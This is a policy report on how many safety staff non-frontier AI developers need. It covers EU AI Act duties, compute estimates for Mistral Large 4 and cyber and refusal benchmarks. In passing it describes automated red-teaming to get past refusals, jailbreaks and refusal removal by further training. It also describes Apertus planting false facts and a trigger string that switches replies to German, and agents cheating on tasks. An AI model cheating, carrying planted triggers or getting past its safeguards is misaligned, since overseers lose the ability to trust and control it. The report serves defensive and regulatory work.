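# How much safety staffing is enough for a non-frontier AI developer

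## What a non-frontier developer is and what its safety staff do

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, from translation to writing software, and companies build it into many different products. A handful of companies train the most capable models. Non-frontier developers are the many other organisations that train their own general-purpose models or substantially modify someone else's. They include start-ups, national laboratories and groups of universities, and many of them are small. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a model from Swiss universities, lists a core team of 17 and some dozens of other contributors. Mistral, a Paris company, is among the larger ones, with 1,000 employees in May 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI*.

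Safety staff are people whose main job is to find, reduce or oversee harm from a developer's models. In a company of forty, one such person is 2.5% of the workforce and is not available to train the model or serve customers. A company that size cannot copy the frontier companies' safety staffing, and it may not need to, since a weaker model can usually do less harm. But a developer with no safety staff is poorly placed to know how much harm its model could do.

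### Where the frontier begins

There is no agreed test for which developers are at the frontier. The test could be what a developer's models can do, how much computing went into training them, or how much money the developer makes. The choice matters because a developer can be near the frontier on one measure and well short of it on another.

Mistral's models are less capable than frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, reported in August that they could not compete with the best American systems or with some Chinese ones. On some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), Mistral's Large 3 performed close to the level OpenAI's models had reached a year and a half earlier. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, is about Mistral's size, with 981 employees according to Google Finance, but it is harder to classify. Shen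 (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, reported that in June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. One benchmark in one month does not settle whether Z.ai is a frontier developer, but it makes "non-frontier" an awkward label.

Results for Sarvam AI, an Indian laboratory that trained its models on computers from the government's IndiaAI mission, depend on the test. *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the larger model wins about 90% of head-to-head comparisons in Indian languages, on a benchmark the company built. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the same model scored 45.0, against 68.1 for OpenAI's o4-mini, which was already from an earlier generation.

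Training compute is easier to determine, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties above a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the training of the largest Apertus model at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifteenth of the Californian threshold.

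For Sarvam's larger model one can make a rough estimate. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (a number that the model learns) and each token (a fragment of text). The model card, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, gives 10.3 billion active parameters, meaning those that the model uses for any one token, and the company trained it on 12 trillion tokens:

6 × (10.3 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP

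Sarvam's model took about a ninth of the compute that Apertus did, not counting the reinforcement learning that came afterwards, yet it is almost certainly better at mathematics and code. On most tests it scores about level with other open models of its size. Apertus remains well behind comparable models in mathematics and code on its own team's benchmarks, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. So compute is only a loose guide to capability, at least at this scale.

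Revenue is a measure of what a developer can afford. SB 53 uses it alongside compute, placing the heaviest duties only on frontier developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that legislators had first set that figure at $100 million. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), or roughly $105 million at the exchange rate in that article. That is just over the old threshold and about a fifth of the new one. Nolan reports that Mistral's revenue run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) passed $400 million in 2025 and that the company is aiming for €1 billion in 2026, which would put it well over $500 million whether or not its models have caught up. Mistral therefore has more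 revenue than Z.ai, although its models are less capable. Neither is a large frontier developer in California's sense unless it has also crossed the compute threshold. Revenue is almost meaningless as a measure for Apertus, which universities give away under an open-source licence.

Capability seems the best of these measures for working out how many safety staff a developer needs, because it most directly affects how much harm a model could do. A frontier developer is therefore one whose models are among the most capable in the world at the time. A non-frontier developer is an organisation that trains or substantially modifies general-purpose models that are not, overall, among the most capable. Mistral, Sarvam and Apertus are non-frontier developers. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project is "not about competing with frontier models".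 Z.ai is on the border. A developer in that position would do well to plan like a frontier company in the fields where its model scores near the top.

The words "at the time" also matter, because the frontier moves and a model can fall behind it without becoming less dangerous. A new model that matches the leaders' models from eighteen months ago can presumably do the harm that those models could do then.

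The definition includes organisations that modify another developer's model, but not firms that use one unchanged. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that modifying a model can raise risk, even unintentionally, by making it more capable or by weakening its safety features. Such modification is common. Ibrahim reports that Apertus alone has more than a hundred derivative versions, including one from AI Singapore for Southeast Asian languages.

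### Five kinds of safety work

Twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models by December 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares these policies. Frontier companies and large technology companies such as Microsoft wrote most of them, but Cohere in Canada, G42 in Abu Dhabi, Naver in South Korea and Magic, a start-up that makes coding models, also published policies. Most of the work the policies describe falls into four categories: product safeguards, dangerous-capability evaluation, security, and governance. Longer-term alignment research, a fifth kind of safety work, is not among the nine common elements METR identified.

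Product safeguards are measures that limit harmful use of a model, such as training it to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for abuse. Sarvam AI built a training set of risky requests, some of them specific to India. It found the hard cases through automated red-teaming, in which software searches for prompts that get past a model's refusals, and paired each with a safe answer for the model to learn. A developer has to repeat this work for every new model. Monitoring accounts and answering complaints go on all year, if the developer can see how people use the model. That is difficult when customers run the model on their own servers. Sales of this type brought in nearly three-quarters of Z.ai's revenue in 2025, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom*.

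Safeguards are harder to maintain when a developer releases open weights, which means publishing the model's parameters so that anyone can run and change the model outside the developer's control. Fully open projects like Apertus also publish the training code and data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who developed Apertus, note that further training can remove any safeguard from such a model, so they filtered toxic and personal material out of the training data. They did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its refusals, and left that to whoever puts the model into a product.

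Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers repeat it for every release. The Apertus team manually questioned its two chat models about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, among other subjects, and found nothing that it thought worth delaying the release for. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as METR describes it, went much further. Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and used a public benchmark of laboratory biology. Much of the labour is in elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability so that the test doesn't underestimate it. Seven of the twelve policies include elicitation, but among the four smaller or less prominent developers named above,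 only G42's policy does.

Security staff protect the model's weights and the developer's systems from theft and tampering. A typical task is to list everyone who can copy the weight files, revoke access for those who don't need it, and set an alert for large transfers. The work continues between launches because theft can happen at any time. Publishing a model's weights makes stealing them pointless, but the developer still has unreleased models and customers' data to protect.

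Governance and legal compliance covers the written rules and the people who apply them. The central document is usually a safety framework, a policy that sets out which severe risks the developer tests for, what results require action and who decides. A more routine task is writing the public summary of training data that the EU AI Act requires. The Apertus team dated its summary 1 September 2025, the day before the model came out. Each release needs documents like this, and between releases staff continue to record incidents, answer regulators and revise the framework.

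Longer-term alignment research is work on getting models, including future and more capable ones, to reliably do what their developers intend. It runs all year and isn't tied to a release date. The Apertus team used its own training run for an experiment that was partly alignment research and partly security research. It planted false facts about Pokémon in the training data, using 50 documents for each fact. It also added 50 conversations, each included twice, to teach the model to reply in German whenever a certain string of characters appeared. The researchers wanted to know whether behaviour planted this early survives the later stages of training. A non-frontier developer can do such a study because it can train a large model from beginning to end, which few outsiders can do.

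Year-round safety work is best measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), and work on releases in person-months. One FTE is the work of one person employed full time, so two half-time people make one FTE. A person-month is the work one person does in one month. Suppose a release needs nine person-months of safeguards and evaluation, and the developer makes two releases a year. That is 18 person-months, or 1.5 FTE averaged over the year. But if the developer has only six weeks between finishing the model and launching it, and none of the work can start earlier, it needs six people for those six weeks.

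Job titles are a poor basis for either count. The Apertus contributor list has groups for pretraining, data, post-training, evaluations and infrastructure but none for safety, though people in those groups did all the Apertus work described above. Anyone counting safety staff has to state which roles they include.

### Enough for what?

"Enough" safety staff can mean enough to comply with the law, enough to finish the necessary work before release, or enough to reduce risk to an acceptable level. A developer can check the first against a statute and the second against a list of tasks and a calendar. The third requires judging how likely and how bad the harm would be, and people will disagree about that.

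Apertus did very well on at least one legal duty, the summary of its training data. AIAL's *Apertus* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave the summary an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, the highest marks in the lab's initial research. It is less clear whether the team finished the necessary work. The team ran a range of safety tests, but the multilingual benchmark it used covers 12 languages, while the later stages of training used data in 149, a shortfall that Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge. They also report results on HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. The larger Apertus model scored 31.9, where lower is better. Two other fully open models, OLMo 2 32B and EuroLLM 22B, scored 22.5 and 8.0, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 38.8.

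The risk was probably acceptable. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, not how much its answers would help someone do damage. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that works with Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. A weak model that answers too freely may add little to what people can find elsewhere. This argument is about capability, so the marks for the data summary are irrelevant to it.

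The gap between law and risk is more serious when the model is stronger. A company with Z.ai's 2025 revenue would owe none of the duties that California imposes only on large frontier developers, however capable its model. As far as those duties go, it could have no safety staff, yet its model would be as useful to an attacker as the same model from a company with ten times the revenue.

A small laboratory with a weak model may pose very little risk and still break the law because nobody there had time to write the required documents. A team can also complete every test on its list before launch and still release a dangerous model if the list was too short.

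## Which legal duties apply and what they say about staff

For most non-frontier developers, the most demanding law is the EU AI Act. It covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and its basic duties start at a level of training compute that small laboratories now reach. Developers of ordinary general-purpose models must write some documents and keep them current. Systemic-risk models are general-purpose models under extra safety rules, and their developers must also run a full risk-management process, which is much more work.

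### Classification under the EU AI Act

Article 3(63) of the Act defines general-purpose models by their generality. Generality is hard to measure, so in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with an indicative compute threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Sarvam's larger model exceeds the compute threshold, and Apertus used 67 times the threshold amount.

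A developer could avoid the Act by staying out of the EU, but selling a model is not the only way to place it on the market. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that, under the guidelines, building the model into a chatbot or app and offering that in the EU for the first time also counts.

Article 53 gives the provider, which is the Act's term for the organisation behind the model, four tasks:

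- write technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models
- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a copyright policy
- publish a summary of the training data

Most providers will look for details in the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from 2025 that describes one way to meet these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider that follows the Code keeps its documentation for at least ten years, normally answers requests from downstream companies within 14 days, and names a contact for copyright complaints. A lawyer and an engineer could probably do all this alongside their other work.

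Article 53(2) exempts open-source developers from the first two tasks if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if they publish the parameters and basic information about the architecture. They still need a copyright policy and a data summary. Apertus should qualify because it has an open-source licence.

Mistral Large 4, which Mistral released with open weights in October 2026, probably doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, notes that any company offering the model as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. The Commission's guidelines treat such terms as incompatible with the exemption.

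Systemic-risk models never qualify for the exemption. Article 51 puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Apertus used about a third less compute than that. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, for example because a great many businesses rely on it. Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold, or once the provider knows that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that the model does not pose systemic risks.

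The legal definition moves with the frontier but the compute figure is fixed, so over time the figure covers more models that are well behind the leaders. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety rules anticipated this in a statement published with the text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They said they had written the rules for only about 5 to 15 providers, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, or at least give providers a fast and reliable way to contest it.

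A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too, if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A company that doesn't know the original figure uses a third of 10^23 FLOP as the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk one. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

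Few modifiers will get that far. Suppose a company trains the largest Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters, on another 100 billion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP

A third of Apertus's original compute is about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly fifty times the compute used in this example. Removing a model's refusals takes far less training than the example did, so a company can make a model considerably more dangerous without taking on any of a provider's legal duties.

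### Is Mistral Large 4 a systemic-risk model?

Mistral does not appear to have published how many tokens it trained Large 4 on, and neither the company nor the AI Office seems to have announced a classification. The public summary of training data may not be precise enough to determine the classification either, because the highest band on the Commission's template is "more than 10 trillion tokens". An outsider can still make two rough estimates.

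The first uses the model's size. Mistral gives 49 billion active parameters. With the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training reaches 10^25 FLOP when

tokens = 10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13

or about 34 trillion. Including the embedding and output layers, which bring Maier's count of active parameters to 52 billion, lowers this to 32 trillion.

The second uses the hardware. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each managed 10^15 useful operations per second, which is an assumption, the time needed to reach the threshold was

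10^25 ÷ (3,800 × 10^15) ≈ 2.6 × 10^6 seconds

or about 30 days. Training actually took roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Sixty days at the assumed rate comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. To stay below it for that long, the chips would have had to average only about half the assumed rate, or roughly a fifth of their rated peak at 16-bit precision.

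These estimates are somewhat at odds. Compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 67 trillion tokens, far more than the 12 trillion Sarvam used or the 17 trillion the newer Apertus 1.5 used. Perhaps Mistral's chips ran well below the assumed rate, or spent part of the two months on other things. If Mistral used 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply. But Mistral also added three weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights, which adds to the total because the Act counts all compute used to improve a model before its release.

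Large 4 is probably over the threshold, though perhaps not by much. Mistral has the actual figure. If the model is over, Mistral could still argue that it ranks well behind the leaders on general tests, although a place among the top five models on a cybersecurity index would make that harder to argue.

### What the Code of Practice requires for a systemic-risk model

Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code turns these duties into ten commitments.

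| Commitment | Main work for the provider |
|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write a safety framework, confirm it at least two weeks before launch, reassess it at least once a year |
| 2. Risk identification | List the systemic risks and write scenarios for them |
| 3. Risk analysis | Evaluate the model, estimate the risks, keep monitoring after launch |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Set risk tiers in advance and use them to decide whether to go ahead |
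| 5. Safety mitigations | Put safeguards in place, such as filters, refusal training and staged access |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model's parameters from theft |
| 7. Model report | Send the AI Office a report on the model before release and update it |
| 8. Responsibility | Assign responsibilities and resources, and promote a healthy risk culture |
| 9. Serious incidents | Track incidents and report them to the AI Office |
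| 10. Records | Keep records for at least ten years and publish summaries where that reduces risk |

Every provider has to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.

Much of this work comes just before a release. The provider must complete a full cycle of identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable before it places the model on the market. If the risks are too high, it adds safeguards and starts the cycle again, so the team may need time for a second cycle. It must also repeat the cycle later if the model, or the way people use it, changes enough to undermine the original decision. Between full cycles, it runs lighter tests at points it has set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

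Commitment 9 requires providers to report serious incidents, which is work they cannot schedule in advance. A provider has two days to report an incident in which its model contributed to serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious security breach, such as theft of the model's parameters, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists what the reports cover, including the chain of events, the harm, the provider's response and an analysis of the root cause. One safety employee cannot cover a two-day deadline all year, given holidays and illness. A developer in this class needs at least a second person who can take over, even if that person normally does other work.

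Signing the Code is voluntary. Mistral, Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha signed it in the summer of 2025, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show the AI Office how it does so by other means.

Signing the Code does not guarantee compliance either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but that only formal European standards give a legal presumption of compliance.

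Providers partly decide how much work the commitments involve. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond what the industry was doing. But companies set their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* argues that providers have so much discretion over methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk that outsiders struggle to compare their results. Two companies with similar models could both follow the Code and put very different amounts of labour into it.

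### What the rules say about staff

Neither the Act nor the Code sets a minimum safety team size, a ratio of safety staff to other employees, or a minimum safety budget. Regulators do set such numbers in other industries. EU airlines, for example, must carry one cabin crew member for every 50 passenger seats. The Code's chairs did propose a figure for the regulator, calling in their statement for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. For companies, the Code addresses staffing only in Commitment 8, which covers responsibility and resources, and in some wording on evaluation teams.

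Measure 8.1 requires the provider to define four responsibilities and assign them to people at different levels of the organisation. The Code also describes an arrangement that it accepts as sufficient:

- Risk oversight means supervising the whole process. A committee of the board or another independent body does this.
- Risk ownership means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents. It belongs to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research.
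- Risk support and monitoring includes carrying out the risk assessments. At least one executive who does not also run research or products is responsible for it.
- Risk assurance means checking that the process works and reporting the result to the board. A head of internal audit could do this.

Few of these people would count as safety staff. The head of research owns the risks but spends most of the week on research, and a board member may spend only a few days a year on oversight. A company could fill all four roles with only one full-time safety person, the executive in charge of support and monitoring. But the measure rules out leaving everything to the head of research, at least in a larger company.

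Measure 8.2 is the nearest thing to a staffing rule. It says the company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of "appropriate" resources (staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge) to the people with these responsibilities. What is appropriate depends on the systemic risks from the provider's models, not on its revenue or headcount. A company of 100 people with a model that can help attackers break into networks therefore cannot justify a tiny safety team by pointing to its own size, though it could do so by showing that its model adds little to what attackers can already do.

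The Code is somewhat more specific about the teams that evaluate models. Appendix 3 requires them to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for, so being good at running benchmarks isn't enough to qualify someone to assess biological risk. They must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and enough compute for long and repeated runs. They also need enough staff and engineering support to notice when a bug, or a refusal by the model, has made a result too low. A small developer can look for specialist knowledge outside the company, but it still needs someone who can set up the tests and understand the results.

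The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is a legal study of Commitment 8. It interprets the commitment by the usual methods of EU law, looking at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule. It also applies the general principles of proportionality and *effet utile*. Under *effet utile*, courts read a rule in the way that gives it practical effect.

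On staffing, proportionality favours a provider whose model is only just above the threshold and poses little extra risk, since a large risk department would be excessive. But *effet utile* counts against a provider that names someone for each role and gives them no time to do it. A provider whose chief risk officer is also its general counsel and head of sales would comply with the wording of Measure 8.1, but it would be hard to argue that the measure was having any effect.

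The study also relates the commitment to good practice in other safety-critical industries. The four responsibilities resemble the "three lines" model common in banks, in which business units own their risks, a separate risk department monitors them, internal audit checks both, and the board oversees all three.

The study focuses on Measure 8.1, which the European Commission considers most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for it. It analyzes Measures 8.2 and 8.3 in less detail and gives a set of priorities for them, but no checklist. A developer can therefore check fairly precisely whether it has assigned the right responsibilities, but has much less guidance on whether it has assigned enough people.

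The AI Office would probably judge resources by their results. A late incident report, an evaluation that stopped when the launch date arrived, or a framework nobody had reviewed for two years would each be evidence of too few staff. A developer that wants to defend a small team should record what work the team had to do before each release, how long it took and what the team left out.

### Relief for smaller firms and for similar models

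The Code offers simplified compliance to small and medium-sized enterprises and to small mid-caps. The EU defines small and medium-sized enterprises as companies with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Small mid-caps are larger companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Mistral and Z.ai, with about 1,000 employees each, are too big for either group. Sarvam or a start-up of forty people might well qualify, but would need simplified compliance only after training a systemic-risk model.

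For companies in these groups, one board member can oversee risk in place of a committee. The board can provide assurance itself by periodically reviewing the process, so the company doesn't need an internal audit department. The company still needs at least one executive assigned to support and monitor risk management. Smaller companies can also ask the AI Office for help with monitoring after launch, and the Code allows them exemptions from some reporting commitments. These allowances reduce the managers and paperwork needed, but the dangerous-capability evaluations still have to be good enough for the risk.

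A provider can also skip some steps if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, raise no materially different risk scenarios and have no known features that would make it riskier. The provider then does not have to use independent external evaluators, for example, or publish summaries of its framework and model report.

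Non-frontier developers can always find a more capable model on the market, but to use this exemption they also need detailed knowledge of the reference model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards. They have that knowledge of their own earlier models but rarely of a competitor's, so the exemption helps most with the second and third models in a series. A developer should not count on it when staffing its first systemic-risk release.

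The exemption from the security commitment is easier to claim. It applies to any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters are already public, on the reasoning that a thief could download the better one. A provider that publishes a model's parameters is also exempt for that model from then on. Several Chinese companies offer strong open-weight models, so many non-frontier developers could probably claim this exemption. They would still want security staff for ordinary commercial reasons.

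### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, left this timetable unchanged. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned "nudification" apps, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A developer that also sells a high-risk system must still meet the duties for its model on the original schedule.

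The AI Office can now demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It began using these powers within weeks. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026 and were less simple than their heading, "Simple request for information", suggests. A request can arrive at any time, and someone who knows how the company trained and tested its model has to answer it. If only one person can do that and they are three weeks from a launch, either the answer or the launch will suffer.

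Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with turnover below €500 million, the limit is therefore €15 million. That is roughly a sixth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, though a fine must be proportionate and could be much lower. The possible fine is large compared with the salaries of a few compliance staff, so saving money on them looks unwise.

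### Thresholds in California, New York and South Korea

Outside the EU, developers of this size mostly fall below the legal thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds as California's SB 53, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

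South Korea's AI law has applied since January 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes it as binding law that requires companies that develop or deploy AI to assess and manage risk. Its duties for the largest models begin at 10^26 FLOP, while its rules on high-impact uses, such as medical devices, apply regardless of compute. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have some provision on assessing systemic risk, but 46% of those provisions give the task to a public authority rather than to companies.

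If Mistral Large 4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it is at twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of the threshold in the other three places. For a European developer of that size, the legal case for employing safety staff comes almost entirely from the AI Act. Sarvam's models and Apertus are below all four thresholds, so no law discussed here requires their developers to test them for dangerous capabilities.

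## How capability and release method set the amount of safety work

Compute thresholds determine a developer's legal duties, but they are a poor measure of how much safety work its model needs. That depends more on what the model can do in a few dangerous fields and whether the developer can still change or withdraw it after launch. Mistral Large 4 illustrates both factors. It is well behind the leading models overall but much closer to them in cybersecurity. Mistral first offered it as a hosted service, running on the company's own computers, and published the weights three weeks later.

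### Why overall rank is a poor guide

General rankings average a model's results over many kinds of task, so they can hide a strength in one kind. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gave the preview of Large 4 an overall score of 38, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. But according to Mistral, it ranked among the top five models, open or closed, on the same company's cybersecurity index. A developer that planned its staffing from the overall score would have put too few people on cyber risk.

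A low rank is useful evidence when a model is far behind on everything. A model two years behind the leaders, as the first Apertus was, is unlikely to lead in any dangerous field unless its developer trained it for one, and a few days of testing should confirm that. Rank is less useful for a model closer to the frontier, or for one whose developer concentrated on coding or biology.

Some risks have little to do with a model's capability. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) cheat to complete ordinary work. Of two recent models from frontier companies, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

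### Screening a model field by field

A better method is to screen the model for one type of risk at a time. The four in the EU's Code of Practice are a reasonable list: cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, the developer estimates what the model can do, compares it with models already available, and then decides how deeply to test.

For misuse, developers need to estimate a model's ability rather than its willingness, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI dealt with this by giving outside testers several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards. Most developers already have something similar in the version of their model from before refusal training.

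Published safety scores often measure how willing a model is to help with harmful requests. Gray Swan's chemical and biological benchmarks, for example, measure the chance that an attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds, but not how much the answers would help someone build a weapon. A developer therefore needs separate capability tests, which are much easier to run in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, a program can check whether an attack worked. In biology, someone with laboratory experience has to judge whether an answer is right and would save an attacker time. Manipulation is probably the hardest to test for, because the outcome to measure is a change in what people believe or do. For loss of control, the developer can give the model tools and realistic tasks and check whether it cheats or exceeds its permissions.

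| Result of the comparison | Depth of testing |
|---|---|
| Clearly weaker than models people can already get | Record the result and screen again at the next release |
| About level | Have specialists probe the model, and run both models on tasks closer to real harm |
| Stronger, or no good comparison exists | Full evaluation, with thorough elicitation, specialists and outside testers |

One model can fall into different rows for different fields. A small team can save a lot of time by doing the full safety work for one field and spending a few days on each of the others.

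### Large 4's cyber results

Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, around 50 billion of them active, and its training compute was probably somewhat above the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. Mistral trained it on a 10-megawatt computing cluster in France. Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, called that a fraction of what competitors use (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

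The public preview opened on 6 October 2026. Ordinary users got a moderated version through Mistral's service. Cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities got the same model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities", and Mistral worked with them to red-team it before publishing the weights.

Mistral reported three cyber results for Large 4 with the preview. The model placed in the top five on the Artificial Analysis index. It scored 82% on a test within that index, in which a model reproduces a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patches it. No other model had scored higher on that test. Large 4 also solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions.

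The index measures defensive work. Artificial Analysis (2026) built it from three benchmarks on finding, reproducing and fixing flaws in source code, none of which requires a model to write a working exploit. The ranking also reflects refusals as well as ability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on the reproduce-and-patch test because they refused to do it, so Large 4's position overstates its skill relative to theirs.

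The released version, which had three more weeks of reinforcement learning, scored 51% on the whole index. If the index is a plain average and the 82% had not changed, the other two benchmarks averaged

(3 × 51 − 82) ÷ 2 ≈ 36%

This would mean Large 4 is much better at reproducing and patching memory errors than at the broader code audits in the other two benchmarks. Stock told Nolan that it was "the best open-weight model on cyber". The chart Mistral published with the weights doesn't support this, since DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56%. Still, LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concluded that the independent tests supported the company's claims about cybersecurity in general but showed weaknesses in programming. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, plans to test the model in depth.

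On this evidence, Large 4 belongs in the middle row of the table for cyber risk, and possibly the bottom one, because none of the results shows how well it can carry out cyberattacks.

### What a 96.6% refusal rate means

When Mistral published the weights on 29 October, it also reported that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public benchmarks (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm), up from 95% for the preview. Among the other open models that Mistral tested, Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%.

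This doesn't contradict Mistral's claim that Large 4 does work other models refuse, because the two results concern different requests. The refusal benchmarks consist mostly of openly harmful requests, while the reproduce-and-patch test gives the model source code and a legitimate task. A model could refuse to help someone break into a hospital and still help an engineer prove that a flaw in the hospital's software is real. Mistral says that Large 4's built-in guardrails make this distinction.

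An attacker can pose as the engineer, because reproducing a flaw helps with both fixing and exploiting it, and the model usually can't verify who is asking. Although the 96.6% is good evidence that Large 4 detects stated bad intent, it is weak evidence about how the model responds to attackers who hide their intent.

Attackers can also retry requests that a model has refused. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, tested 15 open-weight models as agents on 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations, according to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The models complied in about 15% of runs. The figure rose to 28.8% when Arena counted a request as successful if any of five attempts worked. Large 4's 3.4% failure rate would stay the same over five attempts if the same prompts got through every time, and would rise to about 16% (1 − 0.966^5) if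 each attempt were an independent chance. Arena's results suggest that the actual rate would be between the two.

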